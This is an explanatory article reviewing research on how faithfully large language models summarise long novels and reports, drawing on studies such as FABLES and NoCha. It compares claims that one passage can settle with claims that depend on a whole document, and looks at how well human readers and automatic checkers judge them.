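# Unfaithful summary claims that depend on a whole long document

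## Claims that one passage can settle and claims that need the whole document

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a novel, a court file or a company report in a page. People usually ask for such a summary because they do not intend to read the source, so they can't easily tell when it is wrong. Most research on automatic summaries used short sources. Kryscinski, Rajani and colleagues pointed out in *BOOKSUM* (2022) that these lack the causal and temporal links that run through a novel. Summaries of long documents tend to include claims that no single page of the source can prove, such as that a character becomes harder over the course of a novel, that sales fell gradually over a decade, or that a report on balance recommends caution.

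A summary is faithful when the source document supports it, even if the document is wrong. Researchers differ on what counts as support. Under the instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), the automatic judge accepts a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) also allow reasonable inferences and clearly implied information. The choice of standard hardly matters for a claim about where a character works, but it may determine whether a claim about why she went to war counts as faithful, because novelists often leave the reason unstated.

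A claim is one statement taken from a summary and worded so that a reader can judge it on its own. In *FABLES*, a study in which readers checked AI summaries of novels, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had the model GPT-4 split the summaries into claims. They told it to use names instead of pronouns, to include a time, place and cause wherever possible, and to keep each claim to two sentences at most. The claims then went to annotators, people researchers pay or recruit to label claims or summaries.

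A claim's evidence scope is how much of the source a checker needs to judge it, which may be a sentence, a passage or the whole document. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) sorts claims about novels into these three levels. A single sentence or continuous passage is enough to confirm or refute a single-passage claim, while judging a whole-document claim requires combining evidence from across the source.

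*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) separates scope, or how much information a question needs, from dispersion, or how hard that information is to find. Its examples are questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population takes one snippet. Counting the article's syllables takes every word, but the words are easy to find. Working out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy takes snippets from at least two places. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world takes a lot of information that is also hard to find.

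### Four claims about one novel

Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* (2023) is a fantasy romance of about 137,600 tokens (a token, the unit in which models read text, is about three quarters of an English word). Iris Winnow, a young journalist, goes to report on a war between two gods, Enva and Dacre, partly to find her brother Forest, who enlisted and stopped writing. Roman Kitt, her rival at the newspaper, follows her to the front. Kim and colleagues print summaries of the novel by five models from early 2024, each with its list of claims. They released the annotators' verdicts separately in a data file, but the wording of a claim is enough to show how much of the novel someone would need to read to judge it.

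Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced the claim that Iris works at the Oath Gazette in the city of Oath. One sentence from an early chapter would confirm this for the opening of the story, but checking it for the whole story would take much more of the text. In GPT-4's summary, Iris resigns after her mother's death and joins another paper, the Inkridden Tribune. If that is right, the claim is true of the opening but not of the rest. The order of sentences in the summary the claim came from showed which part of the story was meant, but the claim alone does not.

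The same summary puts the wedding of Iris and Roman just before Dacre's forces attack Avalon Bluff, a town near the front. A checker has to see both events and the gap between them. If the scenes are next to each other, one passage is enough.

GPT-4 wrote that Iris "evolves from a correspondent to a key player in the war". The first half of this claim is easy to check. The second half depends on how she affects the war, through to the last chapter, and on whether that makes her a key player. None of the other four summaries gives her such a role. Claude's ends with Iris back in Oath with her brother while Dacre carries off the wounded Roman to fight for him. This does not refute GPT-4's claim, since summaries leave things out, but a careful checker would start with the discrepancy.

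GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, generated the claim that the novel explores love, loyalty and the difficult choices people face in wartime. Strictly, this claim covers the entire book, but it is so vague that it would be true of nearly any wartime romance. A claim about a whole text can therefore still be unlikely to be wrong.

### Quotations that fit a claim without establishing it

Claims that depend on a whole document are usually about change, motive, frequency, theme or absence. Each type requires different evidence, and for each there is a kind of quotation that appears to prove the claim but doesn't.

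| Form of claim | What confirms it | What refutes it | What merely fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Evidence of the old state early and the new state late, with nothing afterwards that undoes it | Failure of either end, or a later return to the old state | One scene from the new state |
| Motive built up from scattered acts | Acts across the text that this motive explains better than its rivals do | A later disclosure of another motive, or acts that cut against this one | One act that the motive would explain |
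| Frequency or trend | A count of every instance, or values for the whole period | A full count or series that comes out differently | One instance, or one year's figure |
| Theme or overall conclusion | Passages throughout that carry it, weighed against everything else in the text | A text that gives it little weight, or finally comes down elsewhere | One sentence on the subject |
| Absence ("X never does Y") | The entire text, without an instance | One instance | Any passage in which X does something else |

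The collection of Karpinska and colleagues includes a documented example of the last row. The false claim is about a mystery by Benjamin Stevenson set on a train, and it states that none of the writers aboard went on an excursion to a gorge because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus had the full book and labelled the claim true, quoting a passage describing about forty folding chairs set out for the festival's guests while the other passengers went sailing. That passage is consistent with the claim. But Juliet, also an accomplished writer, did go on the trip, and the novel reveals only later that the festival had originally invited her too. One counterexample is enough in principle to refute the claim, but establishing this one took evidence from more than one place in the book.

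By contrast, one passage can confirm an ordinary claim about an event, but refuting an invented event takes a check of the whole document. One summary that Kim and colleagues collected says that a woman named Patricia confronts June, who sold the manuscript of Patricia's dead daughter. If the scene existed, one page would have confirmed it. The annotator rejected the claim because Patricia never confronts June, which only someone who knows the whole novel can assert. Claims are therefore hard to sort neatly by how much of the document they depend on, since that depends partly on whether they are true.

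Checkers both accept false claims about motives and reject true ones. The summary of *Divine Rivals* by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has Forest torn between protecting his sister, Iris, and confronting his past actions. A single scene of remorse would fit that claim. The annotator, with the whole book in mind, saw no real effort by Forest to confront anything and thought he mainly wanted to protect Iris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, rejected a true claim from Karpinska and colleagues' set, that a ghost in a Nora Roberts novel is benevolent, on the ground that the text never explicitly calls her that. The text doesn't use the word, but the ghost is benevolent because she plays music to cheer up the heroine, keeps her company and tries to shield her from an evil spirit.

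Such claims may not always have a right answer. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), a classification of the tasks involved in understanding stories, lists a character's motivation as both a local and a global matter, and marks both as questions on which readers may legitimately differ. *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, a study of ambiguous claims in summaries of stories, adds that a forced choice between "supported" and "unsupported" makes evaluation less reliable when the verdict depends on an inference that reasonable people might not draw. The claim about Forest's inner conflict probably depends on such an inference. Kim and colleagues classified the annotator's objection as a subjective judgement.

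Claims about trends depend less on judgment, but it is easier to get their details wrong. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which covers documents that mix text and tables, has grading instructions that require the checker to match the direction of change, quantity, entity, reporting period and unit. A figure gets no credit just because it appears somewhere in the source, and a causal claim needs more evidence than two things happening together. A sentence reporting that revenue fell in the third quarter is consistent with a claim that revenue declined all year, but it doesn't prove the claim because it doesn't cover the other three quarters.

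Claims about themes are hard to cite because too many quotations are relevant. One annotator in *FABLES* felt they could use 20 or 30 quotations for a single broad claim. Another said the accurate citation for claims about a writer's style and intent would be the whole book.

### How accurate parts can add up to a false whole

There are two main ways to produce a long summary. The older, hierarchical merging, goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), work done at OpenAI when its GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cuts the text into chunks, and a model summarises each one. The model then merges neighbouring summaries into a single shorter text, and the merging repeats, level by level, until one summary remains. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did the same by giving a model instructions,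 without special training, and supplied earlier merged summaries as context for later merges. The method is still in use, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025) and *SPD-RAG* (2026).

Three of the five models that summarised *Divine Rivals*, including GPT-4, worked with chunks of 2,048 tokens. The book filled nearly seventy chunks, and merging in pairs took about seven rounds. After the first round, the models had only summaries to work from.

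Chang and colleagues note that, at the bottom level of the tree, a model can end up summarising late chunks without knowledge of what came before. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the local passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Other information is lost as the summaries are combined. A slow build-up of love or resentment may consist of details each too small for any chapter summary, so the final summary can miss a main theme of the book even though every chapter summary is accurate. Errors also compound from one level to the next.

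The *Divine Rivals* summaries contain likely cases of both kinds. GPT-4-Turbo's chunks held 100,000 tokens, so the novel was split into two. Its summary describes Iris's letters from a mysterious figure called Carver and her growing bond with Roman, but unlike other summaries, it never mentions that Carver is Roman. Each claim about Carver may be faithful to some chapter, but a reader of the summary will still think he and Roman are different people. In the summary by Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, the war kills Iris's brother Forest, though the other four summaries have him alive at the end. The same summary still has Iris searching for him. Possibly, early chapters described the war as having taken him from her, a merge changed "taken" to "dead", and no later merge corrected the error.

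*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) comes close to testing the point directly. In one variant, the model merged only sentences copied from the source instead of summaries, so everything it merged was accurate by construction. When Ou and Lapata checked the claims in the resulting summary of one novel by hand, only 48.8% were correct, against 59.1% for ordinary merging and 72.7% when the model had both summaries and source sentences. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single novel and a single model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1, but the low score for the copied sentences is still striking. Ou and Lapata suspect that the model made mistakes because the excerpts lacked coherence when joined together.

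The newer method is to give the model the full text at once, which is possible because context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) now hold entire novels. Claude 3 Opus already worked with chunks of 180,000 tokens, longer than *Divine Rivals*, so it summarized that book without merging summaries of separate chunks.

A model may not cover all parts of a long document evenly. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024), the researchers added documents to a model's input one at a time. On two collections of scientific papers, faithfulness first fell as the input grew and then recovered past a certain length, which suggests that the models had switched to relying on the later documents. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) collects evidence that position effects vary with the model, the length of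 the input and the task. Uneven coverage can easily produce a false trend. Suppose a safety report opens with a year of many accidents, closes with a year of few, and records the worst year in the middle. A summary drawn only from the two ends could report both figures correctly and still be wrong to describe a "steady decline".

Famous books add a further complication because the model may not be relying on the text it was given. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. An automatic judge preferred the full-text summaries overall, but it often preferred the ones from memory for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other books. A claim about the theme of *Hamlet* may come more from critics than from the play. Recent novels are therefore better test material.

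### Three ways to check

The most direct check is to ask someone who has read the source, because they can weigh a claim against everything in the book, including what never happens in it. Showing someone else the evidence is harder. One annotator in *FABLES* knew right away whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was correct but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Isolated facts are easier to document. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can use the intermediate summaries to trace such a fact down the tree to the original text.

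A cheaper method uses an automatic checker, a language model that judges whether a claim is faithful to a source after seeing only a few passages. Retrieval selects the passages that best match the claim. Kim and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages largely by the words they share with a query, and kept the top five, each of at most 256 tokens. For a novel as long as *Divine Rivals*, that is less than 1% of the text. Those passages may well be enough to establish where Iris works. For the claim about her rise to key player, the search will mostly return passages about correspondents and the war, which will tend to fit the claim whether it is true or false. The passage needed to check the claim about the writers on the train may mention only Juliet and a boat, so the search could miss it.

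*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) offers an argument for retrieval besides price, which is that a full text buries the relevant evidence among distractors. With the paper's retriever, a model correctly answered 81.0% of the reading-comprehension questions in QuALITY, which was not statistically different from its score when given the full article. However, QuALITY tests questions rather than summary claims, and many of those questions may be answerable from one passage.

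The remaining option is to give the automatic checker the claim and the whole text. The checker then has all the evidence and can in principle verify claims across chapters, which *LongNovel* (2026), a set of tests built on summaries of novels, treats as essential. But it has to combine evidence over the same distance as the model that wrote the summary, and it may have the same weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus had the full text of the train mystery and still settled for the folding chairs.

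Whole-document claims may differ from single-passage claims in three ways that are easy to confuse: they may be wrong more often, they may be harder for people or automatic checkers to judge, and they may take more reading time or tokens to check. Measuring how often each kind is wrong requires counting the correct claims as well as the false ones, because a count of errors by type doesn't give an error rate. The three differences need not occur together. For example, vague remarks about themes could be right nearly every time and still require reading a whole novel to verify, while wrong dates might be common errors that anyone can catch in a minute.

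## Readers check AI summaries of 26 new novels

Judging a claim about an entire novel takes someone who has read it, and hiring people to read novels from scratch is slow and expensive. So Kim and colleagues looked for people who had already read the books for pleasure. Through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, they hired 14 native English speakers who reported having read recent books, and bought copies of 26 of those books. They wanted recent titles because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Most of the 26 are romances, fantasies and thrillers from 2023. The exceptions include David Grann's *The Wager*, a work of history, and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss*, which dates from 2020. The books average about 121,000 tokens, and range from just under 50,000 for a short romance by Tessa Bailey to 244,000 for the fantasy *Fourth Wing*.

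In February 2024, five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, which produced 130 summaries of about 600 tokens each. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Kim and colleagues checked a random 100 of these claims against the summaries and found nothing added or distorted, so a false claim very probably comes from the summary and not from the splitting.

Each reader checked the claims from all five summaries of a book, in random order, with the searchable text alongside. This took about eleven hours per book. Readers labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partial support (some of the claim holds) or can't verify. They also gave reasons, quoted evidence where they could find it, and commented on each summary as a whole.

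Most labels come from one person, but for two of the books, Kim and colleagues had a second reader label 115 of the same claims. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of them. Since most claims are true, two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers disagreed on 8.7% of the claims, and readers called 7.9% of claims unfaithful across the whole study, so any single "unfaithful" label deserves some caution. Readers were consistent with themselves, though. In five books, 46 claims from the first summary a reader saw had a close equivalent in the last one, and the reader gave both the same label every time.

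### How often the summaries were wrong

Readers accepted about three quarters of the claims in full. The models differed a good deal:

| Summarising model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.7% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 78.2% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
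| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 72.1% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.5% | 2.8% |

A summary usually contained more than 20 claims, so even at Claude's rate, each would have about two flawed claims. Just four of the 130 summaries (five, according to a footnote) contained only faithful claims, and in the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wholly or partly wrong.

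In the raw labels, 23 of Claude's 594 claims (3.9%) are unfaithful, which is slightly worse than its row in the table. The difference probably comes from a merge that Claude refused to do for Emma Cline's *The Guest*. One of the two summaries described the novel and the other described only a table of contents, and Claude replied that the two didn't seem to belong to the same story. GPT-4 extracted claims from this reply as if it were a summary, and the reader found none of them fully correct.

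Seeing more of a book at once didn't guarantee more accurate claims. GPT-4 read the average book in about sixty pieces and GPT-4-Turbo in one or two, yet they had almost the same share of faithful claims, and GPT-4 made fewer outright false ones. The two are different models, so this isn't a clean test of chunk size, but it suggests that Claude's lead may not be due to its large chunks, which held most of the novels whole.

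Vagueness doesn't explain Claude's lead either. Readers commenting on whole summaries complained of vague or generic claims in 38.5% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral, the two least faithful models, and in none of Claude's.

### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues set aside 42 of the claims that readers had labelled unfaithful, because the explanations were unclear, and sorted the other 205 by subject. A claim could belong to several categories, so the percentages here are shares of all category labels. The most common category was the state of a character, place or relationship, at 38.6%. In one summary, a businessman named Phillip Hardwicke turns out to be alive, but in the novel that person is Bella Hardwicke. Events made up 31.5%, causes and effects (including motives) 11.2%, and characters' thoughts and feelings 7.5%. The other 11.2% were what Kim and colleagues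 call high-level claims, about themes, the general setting or the way the author tells the story. One such claim was that a largely linear novel is non-linear and full of flashbacks.

These categories only partly match how much of the book is needed to check a claim. A claim about the setting counts as high-level, but one sentence may refute it. A reader rejected one such claim because the story takes place in Adcova and Nyaxia is the name of the goddess; the summary apparently used the goddess's name for the setting. Some claims about feelings, however, take the entire book to refute. A summary of R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface* says that June admires Athena, and the reader objected that no part of the book shows this. The 11.2% therefore doesn't measure the share of errors that depended on the whole document, and it may be well below the true figure.

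Kim and colleagues also sorted the false claims by the reasoning needed to reject them, which comes closer to evidence scope. One step was enough for 36.8% of the claims. For example, one summary places a gathering at Victor's house, but in the book it happens at Helen's. Another 50.2% needed indirect reasoning. To reject the claim that Alex and Jack in *The Guest* bond over shared experiences, the reader had to compare Jack's wealthy upbringing with the little the novel reveals about Alex. The rest depended on a subjective judgement (7.2%) or on information from outside the story (5.7%).

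However, "indirect" includes claims that need several pieces of evidence, whether on the same page or hundreds of pages apart. It also includes claims that a reader rejected because nothing in the book supports them, such as a statement that a retired spy named Maggie was also a skilled assassin. In a separate count, lack of support accounted for 19.4% of the rejections. The 50.2% figure shows that many errors didn't simply contradict a sentence in the book, but it doesn't measure how far a reader had to look.

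The clearest difference appears when the two ways of sorting are combined:

| Subject of the false claim | Number | One step | Indirect | Subjective | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 101 | 46.5% | 46.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Thoughts and feelings | 26 | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| State | 127 | 39.4% | 48.8% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Cause or effect | 36 | 30.6% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
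| High-level | 36 | 16.7% | 55.6% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

Direct evidence was enough to refute 47 of 101 false claims about events but only 6 of 36 false high-level claims. The numbers are small, and a claim with several labels can appear in more than one row, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. False high-level claims were also several times as likely to depend on a subjective judgement.

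The readers' remarks fit this. The reader who said that the right citation for claims about style and intent would be the whole book and the one who could have used 20 or 30 quotations were both describing trouble with proof. Neither complained of not knowing the answer. Readers also struggled to document claims about emotions and claims that were only partly true. The quotations supported every part of the reader's reasoning in only a little over half of the explanations that Kim and colleagues examined.

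Even a well-chosen quotation often wouldn't have convinced someone who hadn't read the book, because a claim names its characters and the quoted sentence may only use "she". Kim and colleagues note that citing the entire book would be trivial for a claim about who the protagonist is. This is good evidence that broad claims are harder to document, but little evidence of how often they are wrong.

### Whether high-level claims go wrong more often

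Kim and colleagues sorted only the false claims by type, so the error rate for high-level claims can't be calculated without knowing how many the summaries contained in total. About 36 of the 205 false claims, or 17.6%, had a high-level part. High-level claims were therefore wrong more often than average if they made up less than 17.6% of all claims, and less often if they made up more.

The claim lists for *Divine Rivals* give a rough idea of the actual share of high-level claims. Of the roughly 110 claims, 12 to 17 (11% to 15%) concern themes, the general setting or who the main character is, depending on how borderline cases are counted. At that share, high-level claims would be about 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely to be false as the average claim. One novel out of 26 is weak evidence, especially because the models' lists differ so much. Claude's has almost no high-level claims, while Mixtral's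 has four or five.

GPT-4 also dropped some broad statements when extracting claims, so no reader saw them. In a sample of 20 summaries with 371 sentences, Kim and colleagues found that it had dropped 14 sentences (3.8%), 12 of them generic, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters". A sentence like that describes the entire book and would be true of almost any thriller. GPT-4 extracted 450 claims from the sample, so putting the 12 back would raise the estimated share of high-level claims to between 13% and 17%. At 17%, high-level claims would be wrong about as often as other claims.

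The false high-level claims may also come from a few summaries that were badly wrong. The text files contained the full e-books, including the acknowledgements and the author's biography. The end of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy romance, listed the author's social media accounts, and GPT-4-Turbo invented a parallel story about four modern city-dwellers, including an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. The reader complained that the claims were full of digital-age themes, which the novel doesn't address. Once a model has invented part of the plot, its statements about themes will be wrong too, so one such summary can add several errors to a category of only 36.

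Nobody sorted the 417 claims with partial support either, though they outnumbered the 248 unfaithful ones. A broad statement with several parts could easily be partly right, so many high-level errors may be in this group.

The public data would make these gaps fairly easy to fill. Kim and colleagues released every claim with its label, and most with reasons or quotations, but they included no field for the type of claim. Sorting all 3,158 claims by subject would mostly require reading them, while sorting by evidence scope would be harder because it requires knowing the books.

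Later datasets either contain claims from real summaries or separate claims by scope, but don't do both. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, produced new GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 22 of the books and found that the text didn't fully support 14% of 734 claims. They didn't report how the claims divide by scope. *CLIPPER* (2025) has a test set of 1,000 pairs of true and false claims, split evenly between claims about a chapter and claims about a book. But a model generated these claims, and half are false by design, so they can't show how often real summaries contain errors.

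*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* comes closest to providing a rate for each type. The researchers split 16 novels, most of them published after January 2025, into chunks of 4,000 tokens. For each chunk, GPT-4o built a tree with the central theme at the root, supporting points on the branches and details on the leaves. Six models then received entire books and wrote short summaries in answer to 814 questions, each about one chunk. GPT-4o matched every sentence in the answers to a level of the tree and labeled it faithful or unfaithful, so the share of unfaithful sentences can be calculated for each level.

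For questions about meaning and interpretation, 57.5% of sentences about a chunk's theme were faithful, close to the 59.0% for sentences about details. For questions about the story, the figures were 50.1% for broad sentences and 59.7% for details. The researchers concluded that errors occur regardless of the level of abstraction. That conclusion seems hasty, because on story questions all six models did worse on broad sentences than on details, by 7 to 12 percentage points.

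However, the gap may simply come from how the sentences were checked. GPT-4o compared each sentence only with the chunk in question, so a correct sentence that drew on another chapter could count as unfaithful, and broad sentences are probably more likely to draw on other chapters. This may also explain why the scores are so much lower than the ones readers gave in 2024. The themes in this study are also those of passages of about 3,000 words, rather than of whole novels.

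There is weak evidence that broad claims about stories are wrong more often than narrow ones, and the difference looks modest. Nothing in these studies supports the stronger belief that whole-document claims are wrong most often.

### Whether a model can replace the readers

Readers are expensive, so Kim and colleagues also tried automatic checkers. They chose seven books, each shorter than 125,000 tokens and with at least one unfaithful claim. After excluding partly supported and unverifiable claims, they had 723 claims, of which readers had called 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful. A checker received one claim at a time and labeled it true or false. Depending on the test, it was also given no text from the book, the quotations the readers had picked, the five best-matching passages according to the BM25 retrieval formula, or the whole book.

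So few claims were unfaithful that a checker could call every claim faithful and be right 90.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines precision, the share of the checker's "unfaithful" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims it catches.

| What the checker saw | Checker | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims |
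|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Quotations chosen by readers | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The best checker, Claude given the whole book, caught 41 of the 69 false claims. It also rejected 31 claims that readers had accepted, and these made up more than four in ten of its rejections. Its overall accuracy was 91.8%, barely higher than the accuracy of labeling every claim faithful.

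The checker scored low with the quotations readers had picked as evidence because, unlike the readers, it couldn't fill in the rest of the story. The quotations averaged a couple of hundred tokens per claim, compared with about 1,100 for the retrieved passages. Longer retrieved passages improved the results, but the checker still did better with the whole book.

Of the 28 false claims that Claude missed, 75% required indirect reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all the false claims in the seven books. Kim and colleagues concluded that the checkers struggle with reasoning over several steps. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Claude missed 21 claims that required indirect reasoning, and without any such weakness it would have missed about 18, so the difference could easily be chance.

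A model may also be bad at spotting its own mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo caught only 3 of the 17 false claims in its own summaries but 25 of the 52 in other models' summaries. Claude caught 9 of GPT-4-Turbo's 17, so they weren't impossible to detect. These numbers are small too, but they are a reason not to let one model both write a summary and check it.

A later comparison did not find the same advantage in showing the checker the whole book. Metropolitansky and Larson gave the full text to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, which caught only 31.2% and 17.7% of the claims that weren't fully supported. GPT-4o with retrieved passages caught 69.8%, although only 39.6% of the claims it flagged were real errors. It was given much more text than the retrieval checker in the earlier test, with 15 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens each, or about a quarter of an average book. Metropolitansky and Larson also used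 different models for the two approaches and reported retrieval results for the number of chunks that worked best. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that retrieval is better, but it does show that a model given all the evidence may still fail to use it.

Their own method traces each claim back through the intermediate summaries that fed into the final one. A model picks the sentences in those summaries that bear on the claim and gives a provisional verdict. It then does the same with the texts behind those summaries, and so on until it reaches the novel, but it can stop early if it keeps finding no support. When Metropolitansky and Larson had it stop after three failures in a row, it caught 70.8% of the unsupported claims, and 75.6% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. When it stopped after one failure, it caught 86.5%, but fewer than half of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

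The method may suit whole-document claims because the intermediate summaries bring together material from distant chapters. But it only works if someone saved those summaries, and a model that reads a novel in one go doesn't produce any.

### Faults that don't show up in single claims

Splitting a summary into claims loses the order of events and how much emphasis each part gets, so Kim and colleagues asked readers to comment on these separately. Readers found events in the wrong order in 33.3% of Claude's summaries and 36.0% of GPT-4-Turbo's, compared with 46.2% to 61.5% for the three models that worked with small chunks. Reading more of the book at a time seems to have helped with order, unlike with single claims.

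For every model, readers complained about missing information more often than about order. They noted important omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. One reader objected that a summary of *Divine Rivals* left out that Carver and Roman are the same person, an omission that labels on individual claims could not have recorded.

Some summaries gave the end of the book too much space. Readers mentioned this for at least 20% of Claude's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4-Turbo's, which is only about five summaries and two. Kim and colleagues suspect that models have trouble processing long inputs evenly. But long inputs may not be the only cause, because readers made similar complaints about a GPT-4 summary and a Mixtral summary, both made from small chunks.

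This kind of imbalance matters for claims about a whole book. Kim and colleagues quote a reader who said Claude's summary of the romance *Wildfire* was factual and covered the main themes well, but included far too much about the epilogue. Someone who knows a novel only from such a summary may assume the characters were always the way they are at the end.

### What newer models score

The five summarisers date from early 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for recent models, based on readers who know a book judging every claim. The closest study is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five kinds of material, including Chinese web novels. Three raters scored each model's summary and a human-written one on a scale of 1 to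 5, without knowing which was which.

The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on faithfulness and informativeness, averaged over all five kinds of material. Those summaries predate the study, so the models might have been trained on them. Liu and colleagues therefore had other people write 24 new summaries for each kind of material, and the human lead grew. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human writers on coherence.

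A gap of half a point on a five-point scale can't be converted into a number of false claims per summary. The raters also differed from the 2024 readers. They had passed a qualifying test and had the source text in front of them, but they didn't need to have read the novels beforehand, and it is hard to know how thoroughly they checked such long texts.

Liu and colleagues also ran automatic fact checks against outside sources and concluded that human summaries were more reliable, particularly for claims that involve reasoning or synthesis. If so, newer models may still be weakest on claims that depend on a whole document. However, the study reports scores by writer, kind of material and checking method, but not by type of claim, so the denominator is missing here too.

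## True and false claims about 67 novels

For NoCha (from "A Novel Challenge"), Karpinska and colleagues had readers write claims about novels, and for a sample of the claims they also asked how much of the novel someone would need to judge them. In *FABLES*, readers judged whatever claims the summaries contained, and nobody recorded how much of the book each claim depended on. The 23 NoCha readers, recruited much as in *FABLES*, were 18 freelancers and five volunteers, three of whom co-wrote the study. The collection has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Of these books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women* and *The Great Gatsby*. The average book has 127,000 tokens and the longest 336,000.

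A reader began each pair with a true statement about the book, then wrote a false one about the same event or character. The false statement had to contain some truth, and the instructions discouraged just swapping one name for another, since that doesn't make a hard claim. In about 30% of the pairs, a model had produced one of the two claims, sometimes in a *FABLES* summary, and the reader wrote the other.

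Like *CLIPPER*, NoCha can't show how often summaries go wrong, because half of its claims are false by design and the readers tried to write claims that a model would find tricky. The scores measure how well a model can tell a true claim from a false one when given the book.

### Why both claims in a pair have to be right

One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. In the true version, a woman named Nusis cannot work out, despite her skills, what type of portal a key opens, but in the false version she can. The key comes from Rona's wooden chest in both versions. According to the reader's note, the object is actually a cure for poisoning, so there is no portal for Nusis to identify.

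One model rejected the true version on the mistaken ground that the key hadn't been in Rona's chest. It also rejected the false version, but without objecting to the chest. On a test with only the false version, the model would have received full marks, though it was clearly confused about the key. NoCha gives a model credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so the model didn't get credit for this one. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, which *CLIPPER* later adopted.

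OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the eleven models in the 2024 study, labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly but got both claims right in only 55.8% of pairs (344 of 617). Among the pairs it failed, it called both claims true in 134 and both false in 124, and it reversed the labels in the other 15. It received one claim at a time, so it could not check its two answers against each other. All five open models scored below 25% on pairs, which is possible because a model that calls every claim true gets no pairs right.

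Models also made different kinds of errors. Claude 3 Opus accepted both versions in 307 of its 937 pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both in 398. Opus had the higher pair accuracy, 49.4% to 41.0%, but the kind of error may matter more than the score to someone checking a summary, because Opus would tend to miss false claims and Sonnet would tend to flag true ones.

False alarms add up quickly in a real summary because most of its claims are true. If a summary had 100 claims, ten of them false, a checker with GPT-4o's error rates would catch seven or eight of the false claims but also reject about 20 true ones. Nearly three quarters of the claims it rejected would be true. But claims from real summaries are probably easier to confirm than NoCha's. Claude 3 Opus accepted 95% of the faithful claims in the *FABLES* test but only 82% of the true claims in NoCha.

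### Accuracy by evidence scope

Four readers sorted 121 pairs from eight of the books by how much of the book they needed to check the claims. They marked a claim "sentence" if one or two consecutive sentences were enough, "passage" if it took up to three or four paragraphs, and "longer context" if the evidence was scattered through the book. When the two claims in a pair differed, the pair got the wider label. This gave 15 sentence pairs (12.4%), 48 passage pairs (39.7%) and 58 longer-context pairs (47.9%). The longer-context category is broad, and includes claims that depend on two distant scenes as well as claims that depend on nearly every chapter.

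False claims tended to require more of the book to check than true ones. Readers rated 57 of the false claims and 46 of the true ones as having the widest scope. In 12 pairs, only the false version needed evidence from across the book, while the reverse was true in one pair. Invented events are probably part of the reason, since a reader can't rule them out from any single page.

These are the results for the six closed models, which were the only ones to beat guessing:

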